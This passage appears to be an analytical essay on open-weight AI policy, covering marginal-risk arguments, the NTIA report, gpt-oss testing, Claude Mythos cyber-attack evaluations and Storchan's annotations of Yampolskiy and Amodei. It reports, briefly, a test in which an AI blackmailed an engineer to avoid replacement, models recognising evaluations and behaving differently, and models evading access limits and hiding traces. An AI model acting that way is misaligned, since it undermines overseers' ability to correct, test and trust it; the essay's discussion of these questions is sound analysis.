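The organisers put most of their later effort into shared tools. According to François and colleagues, their recommendations informed parts of the French government's AI Action Summit in February 2025, and Columbia and Mozilla launched ROOST, a project to build and maintain open-source safety software. Its plans include consoles where moderators can review and report suspected child abuse, and hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. A platform can use both without the image maker's cooperation. But hash matching recognises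 only images already catalogued, so it misses new ones that an image model can produce.

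## Later evidence on the 2024 judgements, and Storchan's commentary of 2026

In July 2024, five months after the marginal-risk paper appeared, the US government applied the same idea in a report on open weights that the Department of Commerce had to submit to the White House. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published it as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency compared the risks of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be justified. It recommended that the government leave weights freely available for the moment, collect and assess evidence about them, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

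The advice not to restrict open weights has lasted better than the advice to monitor them. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the report in January 2025, and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models. Under an order of 2 June 2026, AI companies can volunteer to give federal agencies 30 days' access to a powerful model before releasing it. Storchan points out that the order explicitly excludes compulsory licences and prior approval. He also reports that the administration, citing national security, asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal unit that tests AI models, to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration put the order into effect. This meant officials could keep collecting evidence that outsiders could not check.

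OpenAI used marginal risk to decide whether to release gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights it published in August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. To test what other people could turn the models into, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and computer security. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. The researchers write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

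OpenAI thus combined two tests, a comparison with other open-weight models and the "High" level. The baseline for the comparison rises with every release, so the comparison alone would allow the slow build-up of risk that critics of marginal risk fear. The "High" level does not move when a competitor releases a model, but OpenAI set it and can change it. Both tests measured only what the model could do. The 2024 framework also covers how well existing defences would cope and how easily defenders could improve them, which a capability score does not measure.

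### Software flaws after Claude Mythos

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in finding software flaws, based partly on one piece of faulty code. By 2026 the tests were much harder. In April that year, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers.

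The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos through a simulated 32-step attack on a company. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack. According to Storchan's summary of the results, it did so in six of ten tries, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also closed, did so in two.

Ten tries are too few to rank the two models firmly. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. It matters more that both finished at all, because even a small chance of error at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose, for simplicity, that every step is equally hard and that one failure ends the attempt. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time then completes the attack in only 3% of its tries. At 95% it succeeds in 19%, and at 98.4%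 in 60%. The 90% model would probably fail all ten tries and look harmless, even though a modest gain in reliability would bring it close to GPT-5.5's score. A low score for an open-weight model on such a test would therefore be poor evidence that its successor will be safe.

A simulated network is also easier to attack than a live company, whose staff may notice the intruder. The simulation tested an entire attack, whereas the 2024 verdict was about finding flaws. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The narrow claim of 2024 has therefore held up better than a headline about Mythos would suggest.

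Not all of the assumptions behind it have held up as well. One was that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That is now hard to assume, because a model can carry out, without help, an attack that no model could complete a few months earlier. An analyst using the 2024 framework today would therefore have to redo the analysis.

Another assumption, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, held for Mythos. Anthropic first gave the model to organisations whose software many others depend on, including JPMorgan, Broadcom and Cisco, so that they could repair it before similar models spread. Storchan quotes the project's report that its partners each found hundreds of critical or high-severity flaws, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. These figures are the participants' own and cover flaws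 found, not flaws fixed, since someone still has to write each repair and every user has to install it.

This head start was possible because Anthropic kept the weights private. The developer of an open model could also give defenders a few months with it before release, but attackers would have the same tool from release day. Defenders would still have better access to their own systems.

How long a head start lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, with American closed models. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. Both sides have since released much stronger models. The French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Les modèles à poids ouverts chinois n'accusent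 désormais plus que 4,4 mois* that a more recent Mozilla Foundation study found Chinese open-weight models only 4.4 months behind American closed ones and about five times cheaper. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in a small gap, although a small gap also strengthens the argument of those who fear open weights.

Models can improve a lot in 4.4 months. Storchan cites an estimate by the research group METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. If the same lag applied to task length, the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models.

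The lag gives a rough idea of how long defenders have before open-weight models match Mythos Preview at hacking. Counting from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its programme for defenders, they would match it by late August. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models follow that trend 4.4 months behind, they will match it only around March 2027. The later date is more plausible, because Mozilla's figure is not specific to hacking and the study found that closed models keep a slight advantage on long, complex tasks such as a 32-step attack.

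None of this measures the marginal risk of open weights. Both models in the British test are closed, and their scores show what AI can do for an attacker with full access. To estimate the added risk of an open model, an analyst would have to know how much of that help criminals could already get from closed models, despite monitoring and refusals, and how many flaws defenders had repaired before the open model's release. If criminals can get round the safeguards, the help already available to them grows as closed models get better at attacks. An open model with the same abilities adds far more risk if the safeguards work. The 2026 tests make it more important to know whether they do, but don't settle the question.

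### Storchan's notes on Roman Yampolskiy

Storchan's own views are easier to find in 2026 than in 2024, because in 2026 he wrote under his name alone. But he was commenting on other people's words, in an interview and an essay that Le Grand Continent published in French. He added an introduction and a series of notes to each. He does not say in either whether developers should publish their models' weights, although several of his remarks are relevant to that question.

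In *L’IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?*, published on 2 May, Storchan (2026) introduces an interview that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gave to the YouTube channel Triggernometry. Yampolskiy argues that people cannot indefinitely control something more intelligent than themselves, so nobody should build it, a solution Storchan calls radical. In his notes, Storchan adds missing context and sometimes corrects Yampolskiy. When Yampolskiy says that the most-cited computer scientists agree the technology is dangerous, Storchan replies that the Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton reject such fears. The interviewer also brings up an experiment in which an AI blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. Storchan notes that this happened in 96% of the tests, but that Anthropic had designed the fictional scenario to leave the model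 few ethical options and nobody had observed the behaviour in real use.

In his introduction, Storchan distinguishes AI safety from AI security. He uses "safety" to mean protecting people from a model's own dangerous behaviour. His examples are a model that breaks its rules to please its user, one that detects it is being tested and behaves differently, and one that gets round limits on its access and then hides the traces. Security, in his usage, is the protection of AI systems and the infrastructure around them from attack and malicious use.

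The distinction between safety and security is useful for open weights, because the misuse that Kapoor and colleagues studied falls almost entirely under security. Publishing weights gives criminals a tool that they control, but it may also help with safety, since more researchers can examine how a model behaves and why. A person could therefore accept that open weights worsen security and still favour them for their safety benefits, or accept those benefits and still oppose open weights on security grounds.

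But Storchan does not apply the distinction consistently. In his first note he places Yampolskiy clearly on the side of security, which he describes there as keeping models from malicious use. Yet most of the interview is about an AI that harms people because it is indifferent to them, and Yampolskiy says explicitly that this requires no human criminal. By Storchan's own definitions, that is a safety problem.

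Storchan's most useful remark for judging a release is that safety evaluations give lower bounds on risk and no real guarantee. A test shows that a model can do at least what it did in the test, but not that it will never do more. He contrasts this with crash tests. A car does not behave differently because it is on a test bench, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised an artificial scenario and wrote that somebody was probably evaluating it.

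OpenAI's researchers tried to draw out the most dangerous abilities of gpt-oss, but their result is also a lower bound, because someone with better methods or more money may get more out of the model. Open weights make this limit more serious, since OpenAI cannot recall them if the tests missed something. Storchan does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his remark.

Storchan disagrees with Yampolskiy about safeguards. Yampolskiy claims that safety research only adds filters and prohibitions and leaves the model itself unchanged. Storchan answers that researchers also change the weights, for instance by training a model on human or AI judgements about which answers are better. He says other techniques aim to make a model useless to anyone who tries to switch off its safeguards. These techniques matter most for open models, whose users can remove filters, but Storchan gives no evidence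 that they work. In another note, he mentions that xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 after the company added three instructions to the model's standing directions. This is a reason for caution, because whoever runs an open model writes those directions.

Storchan is more hopeful about computer security. He writes that the systems best at finding and repairing flaws are also the best placed to exploit them, and he cites Mozilla researchers who accept that nobody can remove every flaw, even from well-managed software. But he thinks advanced AI could reduce the attackers' structural advantage. Kapoor and colleagues made much the same argument in 2024, and Storchan still held it after Mythos, though he now qualified it with "could".

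### Storchan's notes on Dario Amodei

Six weeks later Storchan annotated a French translation of Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wanted governments to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to be able to block those with unacceptable risks.

Amodei presents Mythos as proof that AI now has strategic consequences, while Storchan observes that no single actor has ever held frontier capabilities for long. His best evidence is that GPT-5.5, a competitor's model, succeeded twice in the British test. His observation can support either side of the argument about open weights. If everyone soon has the same abilities, withholding one model achieves little, but a delay of even a few months can be valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, as Anthropic's partners did.

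He also doubts that Anthropic held Mythos back only for safety, and writes that a shortage of computing power probably mattered at least as much. His evidence is Anthropic's statement that it would include a later model, Fable 5, in ordinary subscriptions when it had the capacity. That statement is suggestive, but it concerns a different model and is not direct evidence of why Anthropic restricted Mythos.

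Storchan comes closest to his earlier work on openness when he discusses Fable 5, which Anthropic released together with Amodei's essay. At first Anthropic secretly weakened the model's answers to advanced questions about machine learning. Storchan thinks it did this to slow the spread of self-improving AI and to protect its intellectual property. Researchers protested, and on 11 June the company admitted it had made a bad trade-off and promised to tell users when it switched them to a weaker model. Storchan concludes that transparency about how companies develop AI is a central issue, because open science suffers when only the company knows what it is doing. He sees a growing divide between people who defend open research and people who think AI will soon improve itself and therefore consider it legitimate to restrict access.

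This is his clearest statement in favour of openness in either text, but it is about disclosure, and a company can explain what it has done to a model without releasing the weights. Storchan does not mention that anyone with the weights of Fable 5 could have avoided the hidden downgrade.

Withholding a model's weights does not keep all of its abilities inside the company either. Storchan reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using distillation to extract Claude's abilities on an industrial scale, in breach of its terms. Distillation trains one model on another's answers. All three Chinese companies publish weights, so some of a closed model's abilities may reach the public through them. Storchan calls the breach "alleged" and notes that Anthropic considers distillation legitimate when a laboratory does it to its own models.

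Another note describes former opponents agreeing on a defence outside the model. In June 2026 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening and record-keeping by companies that make DNA to order. People Storchan describes as defenders of open-source AI also signed, including Sayash Kapoor and Aviya Skowron, who had co-written the marginal-risk paper with him. Screening can stop a would-be attacker regardless of which model gave the advice. The 2024 paper had criticised a biosecurity study for leaving out this kind of control on materials.

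Storchan is most critical of the American government. On the night of 12 June it made Anthropic cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He writes that the decision violated all the safeguards Amodei had proposed against arbitrary use of a blocking power, because it was based only on oral evidence, concerned a weakness common to all frontier models, and applied only to Anthropic. For users outside the United States, this is also an argument for open weights, since no government can switch off a copy already on a hospital's own computers. For the same reason, Amodei's blocking power would be useless against an open model once it was released.

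Amodei's proposal would also require companies that build advanced models to protect their weights under rigorous security standards. Taken literally, that rule would bar them from publishing the weights. Storchan adds no note on this requirement, but he explains that the testing rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller developer could publish a capable open model without any compulsory test, although Anthropic expects to revise the thresholds as training becomes cheaper.

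Amodei has since gone further, announcing on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and asking Congress to impose a similar slowdown on all of Anthropic's competitors (Taurel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*). An American law would not automatically bind the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open weights. If they kept their pace while the American laboratories slowed down, a six-week delay would use up about a third of a 4.4-month lead.
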